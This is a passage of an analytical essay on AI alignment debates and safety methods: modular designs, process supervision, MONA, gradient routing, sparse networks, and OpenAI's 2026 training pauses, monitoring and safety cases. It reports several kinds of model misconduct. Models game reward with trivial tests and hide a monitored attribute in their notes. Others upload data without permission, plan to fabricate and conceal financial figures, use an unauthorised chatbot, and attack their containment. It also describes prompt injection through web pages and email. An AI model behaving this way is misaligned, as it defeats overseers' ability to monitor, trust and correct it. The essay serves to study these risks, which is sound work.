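Shah relies even more than Christiano does on developers fixing problems as they appear. He expects AI to fail in small ways before it could fail catastrophically, and developers to fix the causes, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He would be very surprised if an AI deceived humanity to the point of extinction without anyone having noticed any deception earlier. In 2019 he estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause such a catastrophe, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future.

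Shah's forecast about early warnings has done well. Developers have caught models withholding information, and the attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure that people survived and could learn from. It is less clear whether developers will fix causes or only symptoms. Shah pointed to the amount of research that followed the discovery that AI systems were unfair, but he couldn't explain why other people's intuitions differed from his.

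In a newsletter that summarised the interview, Rohin Shah acknowledged that most of his reasons are quite weak if takeoff is discontinuous. He had put the chance of doom in that case at 70%, with a great deal of uncertainty. Taken at face value, his figures of 10% for the overall risk and 70% for the risk given a discontinuity imply that the probability of a discontinuity is at most 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 14%. Someone who accepts his 70% but thinks a discontinuity is as likely as not should put the overall risk at 35% or more. Much of the disagreement about preparation is therefore about how likely a discontinuous takeoff is.

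### Evolution or breeding

The case for a sharp left turn relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, which Pope (2023) rejects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In the argument he criticises, natural selection is a slow process that produced a much faster one, human learning, which then overtook it. The same would happen in training once gradient descent produced something inside the network that learned faster than gradient descent itself.

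Pope thinks the human case had a special cause. The animals of one generation collectively go through many billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die, and selection keeps only a slight change in the mix of genes. When humans began to pass on what they had learned, that knowledge started to accumulate. A training run has no comparable loss to eliminate, because gradient descent stores what the model learns in its parameters, which developers keep.

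Critics have questioned the biology, and the contrast is less clean than it sounds. Young songbirds, for instance, learn songs from older ones. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* also objects to Pope's sweeping conclusion, because people don't usually discard a comparison when they can explain what happened in it, and a rule requiring this would eliminate most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair, but a past case is still weaker evidence if its main cause is missing from what it is supposed to predict.

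A model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, so most of what it works out during a task is lost afterwards, much as, in Pope's account, most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A future method may let hundreds of thousands of copies keep and combine what they learn, which would be rather like the arrival of culture.

Christiano prefers to compare training with animal breeding, because breeders choose what to select for and can change course when they dislike the result. He guesses that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have both traits across the current range of human ability, and that the method might break down only far beyond it. But breeders judge animals by what they can observe, so the comparison doesn't remove Cotra's worry that a system might behave well only while it is being judged.

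A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to how much supervision each side assumes. If people regularly check and correct an AI's work, its behaviour has a chance of staying aligned as its abilities grow. If the AI learns alone for long periods, experimental results can still correct its mistakes about chemistry, but nobody corrects its values. On this account, developers move closer to the pessimists' assumptions each time they let an agent work longer without supervision. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

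### Two results from 2026

A direct test of whether a safety method carries over would be to apply it, unchanged, to a much stronger model than the one it worked on. Monitoring a model's written reasoning comes fairly close to this, because developers have used it on successive models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

This is evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since a method became less effective as models improved. Developers particularly need this method because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. But the loss was partial, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. In a sharp left turn, good behaviour would collapse as abilities spread, whereas here it became harder to see why the model behaved as it did. The result fits Christiano's picture of gradual change about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's, if developers find a replacement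 before monitoring stops working.

The other result is more encouraging. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems working as researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they were given as targets. This is some evidence for Christiano's prediction that AI would become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. If AI can do much of the work, a short warning is also more useful, because developers can get more research done in the time it gives them.

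Ten successes out of ten is a small sample. Even if the targets were chosen at random from similar failures, a method that worked only 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all ten. Mitigating a failure also does not necessarily eliminate it. Above all, somebody had to identify the ten failures before the automated researchers could work on them. The result shows that AI can help repair known faults in existing models, which is the kind of work Hanson recommends. To learn whether the repairs carry over, Anthropic would have to apply them to a much more capable model and look for failures outside the original ten.

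## Can powerful AI be built from parts that people understand?

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by building a powerful AI from parts with known functions instead of training it as a whole. They would have a design before they had the system, and they could test each part separately, as makers of water heaters do. Some researchers propose assembling such an AI from many limited ones. Others propose supervising each step of a task instead of only its result, or using ordinary training but controlling where in the network knowledge ends up. The objection to all these approaches is that systems trained as a whole have usually outperformed systems that people structured by hand.

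### A service for every task

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building a single superhuman agent. A large collection of AI services would together have general intelligence, with each service doing a bounded task such as translating books, designing spacecraft or proving theorems. One of these tasks would be developing new services. AI would still speed up its own development, but through something like today's research process, with many tools and products, instead of inside one program that rewrites itself.

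Drexler assumes that the trained networks inside services will remain opaque, and relies on controlling what goes into and out of them rather than on understanding how they work. A component can't pass on information that it never received. If a network can use an efficient calculator during training, building arithmetic into its parameters would barely improve its performance, so the calculations go through a part that people can watch. People can also tell what a system is working on from the requests that services send each other. A food-production system's request for help with cooking and delivery is no cause for concern, but a request for help with synthesising neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

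Developers would test both the components and the assembled system. They could test a vision system, or a model that predicts what people will approve of, in many settings before using it in a product. Drexler thinks the results would be easier to interpret than those from a complete agent, which might have an incentive to deceive its testers. Developers could also have one service propose a plan and an independent service look for faults in it.

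He admits that this would not solve the whole problem. Stable components can combine into something that behaves like an agent even if nobody intended it, and a collection of services that can build any AI can also build a dangerous one. He expects unwanted interactions to be routine, and he expects developers to learn from them which arrangements to avoid. That works only if the early accidents are mild enough to learn from, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether they will be.

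Later systems have weakened one of Drexler's arguments. He wrote that skills far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", because efficient design removes whatever the task doesn't need. Just as a race car can't carry a load of passengers, an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. He also asked what it would mean to train one system end to end for conversation, driving and AI research, since it was unclear what inputs, outputs and objective could cover all three. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month later, and training a network to predict the next token turned out to cover a surprising range of tasks. One network can now translate, write programs and plan routes.

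In 2023 Drexler conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his case against putting broad abilities into a single system. He noted that people still adapt general models to narrow roles. But a general model in a narrow role differs from the components he had described. If it is used for translation, testing how well it translates doesn't cover the other things it can do, so developers have to rely more on limits around the model.

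### A patchwork that nobody planned

A collection of limited agents might also become generally intelligent by accident. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this possibility "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent sends a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the coordinator writes the summary. None of these agents can produce the analysis alone. With enough agents, tools and standard ways of communicating, such groups might eventually do everything that people do.

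Each agent would need its own tests. Its owners would have to show that it resists manipulation by other agents, and that authorised people can stop both the agent and any work it has handed to others. But verifying each agent does not guarantee that the system they form is safe, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, points out. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also track the hardest tasks that any group of agents can solve. They would monitor which agents work together, and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information and might be turning into a lasting "intelligence core".

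The number of possible groups makes this difficult. Four agents form six pairs, but a thousand form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Nobody could test them all, so testing would have to focus on groups that actually form. Tomašev and colleagues want this to happen in a controlled market with monitored connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for higher-risk industries may first have to prove themselves in a completely sealed market. Such a market protects people only if its containment works, and the containment of OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026.

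Some failures arise only from how the parts interact. In the financial report, the third agent might pass on revenue in thousands of dollars to a fourth that expects millions. The fourth would then do a correct calculation on wrong figures, much as happened with NASA's Mars probe. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that the second agent reads, and these might be passed on with the text to the agent that runs code. Agents that react quickly to each other could set off a cascade, like a flash crash on a stock exchange. They could also collude without agreeing to, since economists have shown that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. And the whole network could become generally capable without anyone noticing, because no single company owns it and would test it.

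Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because messages between agents are external and people can record, delay or block them. This is probably their best argument. Investigators would have a record like the one Uber's self-driving car left, provided the messages mean what they appear to mean.

It is less clear that the agents would differ enough from each other. Tomašev and colleagues say that many agents may be copies of one model, which they count as an advantage for coordination. But their safety plan, like OpenAI's layers of protection, adds little if the agents, their monitors and the AI judges that settle disputes have the same blind spots.

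A patchwork could also become powerful suddenly, even without a single training run. Tomašev and colleagues mention that someone might connect a better coordinating program, which would immediately improve how the whole network divides its work and chooses its tools. The agents would not have changed, so the tests on each one would still be valid, but nobody would have tested the network in its new form.

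### Marking the working as well as the answer

A developer can also divide the task instead of the system. The research organisation Ought recommended judging an AI by how it reaches an answer. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) calls this process supervision and contrasts it with outcome supervision, which rewards only the result. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space.

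A school problem shows which errors each kind of supervision catches. A car travels for one hour at 30 kilometres an hour and for another hour at 60. Its average speed is the distance divided by the time, or 90 ÷ 2 = 45. A model that averages the two speeds also gets 45. If the car instead travels 60 kilometres at each speed, it covers 120 kilometres in three hours, so the right answer is 40, but the model still gives 45.

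| Problem, and who checks the steps | Checking the answer | Checking the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal times, competent checker | Misses the error | Catches it |
| Equal distances, competent checker | Catches it | Catches it |
| Equal distances, checker who also believes in the shortcut | Catches it | Misses it |

Step checking catches correct answers that a model reached for the wrong reasons. This matters for safety because such a model passes its tests and later fails on slightly different problems. But step checking misses mistakes that the supervisor shares, which answer checking catches. Supervisors are more likely to share or overlook mistakes as the work gets harder, so step checking becomes less reliable with very capable systems, where people need it most.

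Experiments on mathematics roughly support this. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding only the answer was enough to get the answers right, and needed less labelling. They needed feedback on the steps, or a learned approximation of it, to get the reasoning right as well. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of solutions with a correct answer, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier result.

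On harder problems, step checking also improved the answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on labelled steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. OpenAI said in its summary of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that it did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for research on supervising AI, still describes this question as open for medicine, law and biology, where the steps are less distinct and people disagree more about what counts as an error.

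Ought cares most about questions whose answers nobody can check in time, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. It would break them into short tasks that a person can demonstrate and judge. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, an AI would list candidate studies and check whether each was a randomised trial, had participants similar to that person and was free of glaring flaws. Only studies that passed every test would count towards the answer. This procedure is sensible, but it works only if the task divides into steps that make sense separately, and no one knows how much of an experienced scientist's work can be divided that way.

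### Rewarding a plan before anyone knows the result

Checking each step doesn't help much if an early step corrupts the later checks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives an example from programming. A model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, which has to pass them. It gets one reward if the tests are correct and another if the program passes.

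Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and another point if the model's program passes them. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and always passes trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so thorough tests earn 1.6 points on average and trivial tests earn 2. The model therefore learns to write trivial tests, even if a supervisor checks that every test is correct.

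MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains a model on each step without counting rewards from later steps. Instead, a supervisor judges in advance how useful the step will be. If the supervisor gives thorough tests 0.9 points for usefulness and trivial tests 0.2, the model gets 1.9 points for the thorough tests and 1.2 for the trivial ones. The model can no longer gain by setting up an easy reward for later, even if the supervisor would have missed the trick.

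In the experiment, a fairly small Gemini model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored high on tests it had written itself but low on good tests it had never seen. The MONA version earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a monitor checked a model's notes on a loan application for the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes and then use it in its decision.

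The method doesn't prevent faults that earn reward within a single step, such as flattering the user. It also gives up good strategies that the supervisor can't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts, who saw only after the game how good it was. A supervisor scoring moves in advance would probably have given it a low score. In January 2025, eighteen months before the attack on Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited.

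The amount of human labelling is another difficulty, since Lightman and colleagues needed about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a paper on locating mistakes in reasoning, mentions methods that partly automate this work. One of them, Math-Shepherd, rates a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. That works for school mathematics, but it makes the rating depend on the outcome again. Farquhar and colleagues exclude feedback that depends on what actually happens after a step, and found that the model could learn to cheat again when they allowed such feedback.

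### Choosing where knowledge goes

Both approaches so far leave the inside of a network alone. In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to influence it, called gradient routing. In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. With gradient routing, developers decide which examples may change which parameters. They multiply the slope in each step of gradient descent by a number *m*, called a mask:

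new *w* = old *w* − step size × *m* × slope

In the earlier example with one parameter, the first step raised *w* from 1 to 1.8. The step is the same when *m* = 1, but when *m* = 0, *w* stays at 1 and the network learns nothing from that example at that parameter.

Suppose developers want to be able to remove a language model's knowledge of viruses. They set aside some neurons in several layers. When the training text concerns viruses, *m* is 1 for those neurons and 0 for the others in the same layers. For all other text, *m* is 1 everywhere. After training, they delete the reserved neurons, which removes much of the knowledge. A little more training on other text then repairs any accidental damage.

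Cloud and colleagues tried this on two models. They removed forest stories from a 28-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories, and virology from a 700-million-parameter model. In the virology experiment they applied the mask only to a short list of words, but deleting the reserved neurons also made the model worse at predicting other words in texts about viruses. This is probably because once the reserved neurons hold some of a topic, the network uses them for related text too, which leaves less error to correct elsewhere. The effect is useful because no developer can label every sentence about a dangerous subject.

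In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested an improved version on a 254-million-parameter model trained on the text of Wikipedia. After they deleted the model's knowledge of biology, restoring it took seven times as many retraining steps as it did for a model that had undergone standard unlearning. The model needed only a few per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

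This gives developers one boundary inside a trained network that they can test by deleting what lies behind it. But they have to name the knowledge in advance, so it offers little protection against an ability that nobody expected. It also doesn't show how the network uses the knowledge on either side of the boundary. And a user can still put the missing information into a prompt.

### Networks with almost no connections

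In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network easier to understand by training language models in which nearly every parameter was exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each table of parameters and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. At that level, a layer that could connect 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others would have about 1,000 connections instead of a million. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons or use one neuron for many concepts.

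The researchers then wrote twenty simple tasks in the programming language Python. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this was small enough to describe completely. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single marks. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

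Another circuit averaged a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text to track how deeply a list was nested inside other lists. Because a long text would dilute this signal, the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long inputs, and it did. Few explanations of trained networks have let researchers correctly predict a failure before anyone observed it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary training run costs $100 million, the sparse version would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao told MIT Technology Review that the models were at most about as capable as OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. The researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They have started to train sparse models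 that imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. The sparse model could then help explain a network that people use, but only where the two work alike.

### Proof instead of tests

A few researchers want guarantees that don't depend on testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model predicts what an action will do, a specification states which results are unacceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI's actions avoid those results, or puts a limit on their probability. For a water heater, the world model would contain the physics of heat and pressure, and the specification would set a maximum pressure. The verifier would have to prove that no command from the AI could push the pressure above that maximum. The AI could be completely opaque, as long as something checked each command before it took effect.

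Engineers have proved important properties of ordinary software. By 2009 a team in Australia had proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The project took about 20 person-years. Much less has been proved about neural networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In 2024 Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that understanding a network's mechanism better made shorter proofs possible, which is one reason to want readable circuits.

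For language models, the most practical guarantees concern the software around the model. Tomašev and colleagues mention CaMeL, a system in which a separate program enforces rules about where information may go. If an email contains a hidden instruction to send a confidential file to a stranger, the model may follow it, but the program tracks where the address came from and blocks the transfer because the source is untrusted. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built CaMeL, report that an agent with this protection completed 77% of tasks on a standard test, compared with 84% without it.

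CaMeL works because the rule is about data and addresses, which a program can track. Nobody has written a specification for "this plan will harm no one", or a world model detailed enough to check it. AI systems have become good at writing proofs that a computer can verify, so proofs may soon be easy to produce, but people would still have to decide what to prove. No one has demonstrated a formal guarantee that a general AI model is safe in open-ended use.

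### The bitter lesson

In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton summed up seventy years of AI research in an essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, later performed better. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

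Ought raised the same objection to its own proposal, and wrote that structured systems for vision and language were by then much worse than those trained end to end. It also explained why even parts that start out meaningful tend to lose their meaning. Developers measure how well the whole system works and adjust its parts together to improve that score, which nearly always helps. After a while, nobody can interpret any part on its own. For example, MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, has a network that is supposed to predict what an action will change. But nothing forces the network to keep to that role, as Glasmachers warned about such parts in general, and its predictions need not describe the game in a way that any player would recognise.

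Later developments mostly fit this account. Ought had imagined a question-answering system in which separately trained networks wrote search queries, picked out relevant passages and summarised them. In February 2025 OpenAI released a research agent that did all of this with one model, trained end to end on difficult browsing tasks. Step checking also lost ground. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 reasoning model mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had also tried rewarding individual steps, but steps were hard to define and to check, and the model learned to exploit the judge.

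The essayist Gwern Branwen had made a related argument against limited AI services in 2016. He distinguished tool AIs, which only answer questions, from agent AIs, which also act. An agent can choose what to look at next, run an experiment and learn from what happens, while a tool has to wait for a person. He therefore expected agents to be more useful and more intelligent, and expected customers to prefer them. The success of agents that work for hours supports his view over that of Drexler, who saw no compelling practical reason to build general agents. But an agent can consist of separate parts. Gwern's argument counts against modules mainly because people usually improve agents by rewarding success at the whole task, which tends to adjust everything that contributed to that success.

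Systems made of several agents are now subject to the same pressure. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which can divide a job among up to 100 subagents. Moonshot trained the coordinator by reinforcement learning but kept the subagents frozen, because when all the agents change at once it is hard to tell which ones contributed to a success. This is encouraging because the developers had a practical reason to keep some parts fixed. But freezing a part doesn't make it easier to understand, and these subagents were themselves language models. The coordinator could also learn to give them instructions that work for reasons nobody has examined.

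The objection is much stronger against some of these proposals than others. Sutton objected to building in human knowledge that limits what a program can learn. Gradient routing lets the network learn in its own way and only restricts where it stores some of what it learns, so it loses little performance. CaMeL puts its rules outside the model and completes seven percentage points fewer tasks. Weight-sparse networks also learn freely, but they need up to a thousand times as much compute, so they can't compete with ordinary models and are useful mainly for research. Step-by-step supervision is somewhere in between, and the performance it loses depends on how often the best strategy is one that a person would not have approved.

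Even a small disadvantage in speed or price can matter. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, buyers may choose agents without them. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful developers charge more. The law can also limit how far companies cut safety to compete. Aircraft makers, for example, do not leave out the second engine to save money. Waymo combines end-to-end training with explicit descriptions of the road, which suggests that developers will keep readable parts where an accident would put them out of business.

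### Parts that make self-improvement easier

If the objection were wrong and engineers could build a powerful AI from well-understood modules, testing would be much easier for them. But Yudkowsky's remark about modular, locally testable components implies that it might be much easier for the AI too.

A modular AI could try improvements to one module at a time instead of testing every combination, and it could use a clear specification to detect when a change had broken something. An AI made of one tangled network would have to retrain itself, which takes longer and risks changing its goals. Opacity may therefore slow the original kind of foom, in which a program redesigns itself, but it does not slow a rise in capability during training.

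Drexler would answer that developers should keep the tools that improve AI separate from the AI systems they produce, with people deciding what to build and when to release it. But a modular design does not enforce that separation. Developers would have to maintain it even when connecting the two would speed up progress, and under the same competitive pressure that has already led them to train their modules together.

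## Can a training run be made safe while it is under way?

If developers keep training their most powerful systems as a whole, they can still try to control the run. They can limit what the model can access, watch what it does, test it at intervals and stop when something looks wrong. These measures don't require a system made of parts that people understand, so any company able to train a large network can attempt them. OpenAI tried most of these measures in 2026, usually because something had already gone wrong.

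### Harm before release

Inspecting a model before release can come too late, because the model may be able to do harm during training. A language model is harmless in pretraining, when it only predicts text. In reinforcement learning, however, it practises on tasks, often by running code and using tools on real computers. A model that is good at finding security flaws has that skill while it practises, whether or not the company ever releases it.

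Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes six incidents that OpenAI reported on 16 September 2026, all from training or evaluation. In one, a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said the six cases did not indicate how often its models behave like this. Neither incident sounds disastrous, but a review that began at release would have come too late to prevent them.

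Once a model is finished, employees may let it work on the company's code and infrastructure long before customers can buy it. OpenAI's policy has partly addressed such internal use since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defined two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, need adequate safeguards before deployment. Models at the Critical level, which could open new routes, also need safeguards during development.

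The difficulty with this rule is that the company must test a model to find out whether it is Critical, so the model must already exist. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still unreleased. That day, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The requirement had previously covered reinforcement learning and evaluations but not all other uses.

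### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It described further pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the largest run restarted ten days later.

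| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Research workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access | From July, with workloads returning one at a time | Isolated the workloads more strongly and checked each one |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks in summer | Attacked and strengthened its own research environments, and extended monitoring |
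| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and tests, and put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attacked its own containment, repaired the flaws it found, and cut off live internet access |

The last pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in a training run consulted an outside chatbot that it had no permission to use. The model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, but failed. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. An automatic stop that the staff expected did not happen, and in the confusion the run continued for about two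 and a half hours.

In this case detection worked, but the decision to stop failed. In August OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert was in that class, the run should have ended within an hour. OpenAI has since built what it calls a control room. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the control room can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research project to have its own off switch. This removes one cause of delay, but somebody still has to give the order.

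Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said in October that they had not verified the repairs.

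Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Later in the year it delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relies on TechCrunch, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incident.

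Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that what matters is whether laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable standards, not how long they stop. By that measure, the record is mixed. Eleven days were enough to repair and test a containment system, which people had designed and could take apart. OpenAI did not require a study of the model's internal mechanisms, which could have taken much longer.

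### What a developer must show before a run continues

On 28 September, while its strongest models were still idle, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability.

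A safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about development, which includes training. This is harder because training changes the model at every step, so an argument that is right about one checkpoint may be wrong about a later one. The developer must either make an argument that covers every model the run might produce along the way or renew the argument at intervals.

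The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that OpenAI's guidelines divide the technical argument into alignment, containment and monitoring. Containment depends least on the model's inner workings, because the developer must show that the sandbox and the network around it can confine the model, and these are ordinary software with known parts. The main evidence comes from letting checkpoints from the run try to break out under controlled conditions, though a later checkpoint may be better at escaping.

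Monitoring requires some knowledge of the model's internal workings. The first layer of OpenAI's system consists of classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which also examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If such a system checked a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have 1,000 false alarms to review. At half an hour each, this would take 500 hours a day, or more than sixty people on eight-hour shifts. The automated investigators are partly meant to reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. The classifiers also depend on a correct interpretation of the model's internal activity. Training can change what that activity means, so someone has to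 recheck the classifiers as the run proceeds.

The alignment argument depends most on what happens during the training run. OpenAI recommends cleaning the training tasks and penalising models that exploit them, because models learn to cheat from tasks that reward cheating. It also says that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader marks down a model for writing that it intends to cheat, training can stop the model from cheating or just from writing down its intention, and the latter may be easier. Withholding the reasoning from the grader preserves it as evidence for the monitors, though it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

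The rest of the evidence comes from tests. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, took the opportunity in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra would behave the same way outside a test. Under the guidelines, developers should therefore track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which a run must not continue. Behaviour alone can't establish that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so this part of the case will stay weak until interpretability improves. OpenAI more or less accepts this. It wrote in its November account of how it manages risk that alignment is less certain during training, so it relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring then.

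IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its incidents in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The automatic pause would not have helped on 20 September, when a person responded within three minutes. The vetoes are more promising, but the managers who hold them all work for a company that loses time and money whenever a run stops.

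If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should also be able to trace where else they have used it. It may have written training data for another model or graded another model's answers. Stopping the misaligned model's training run would not undo its influence on the other model.

### Smaller steps and stopping rules

A safety case is easier to renew if the model has not changed much since it was last made. Developers can therefore increase training in stages, test the model after each stage, and decide beforehand which results will make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies set conditions for halting development and schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

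The best-known rule of this kind came from the first version of OpenAI's framework, in 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about it, summarises the rule as a test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective computation doubles, where better algorithms count as if they were extra hardware. Before each test, developers fine-tune the model for the dangerous skill, so that they measure what it could do rather than what it does by default. The post favours lower thresholds. Frequent tests are of little use if the threshold for stopping is set at a level of capability that is already too dangerous.

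The more suddenly abilities appear, the closer together the tests must be. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability associated with induction heads, developed over a fivefold increase in computation, and argues that another important change could take a threefold increase or less. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, so tests at every doubling would fall within it at least twice, and tests at every fourfold increase, the interval Anthropic used at the time, at least once. If an ability develops over a threefold increase, tests at every doubling would still catch it partway, but tests at every fourfold increase would have about a one in five chance of missing the transition.

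A stopping rule also needs a margin. Suppose a company never wants a model to exceed 50% on a test of cyberattack skill. Scores have risen by up to 10 points between tests, and each measurement may be off by 5 points. The company should then stop at 35%, since a model that scores 36% might really be at 41% and reach 51% before the next test. This margin only covers growth at the rates seen so far. If the next stage adds 30 points, a model that scored 34% will be well past the limit before the next test. Staged training therefore protects well against steady growth in capability but poorly against the kind of jump the first premise describes. Even a perfect test would measure only the checkpoint it was run on, and checkpoints can be misleading about the final model.

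In November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt such stages. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed each of several capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to define the stages partly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.2 gives a perplexity of about 9, as if the model were choosing each token from nine equally likely candidates, and a loss of 1.98 gives about 7.

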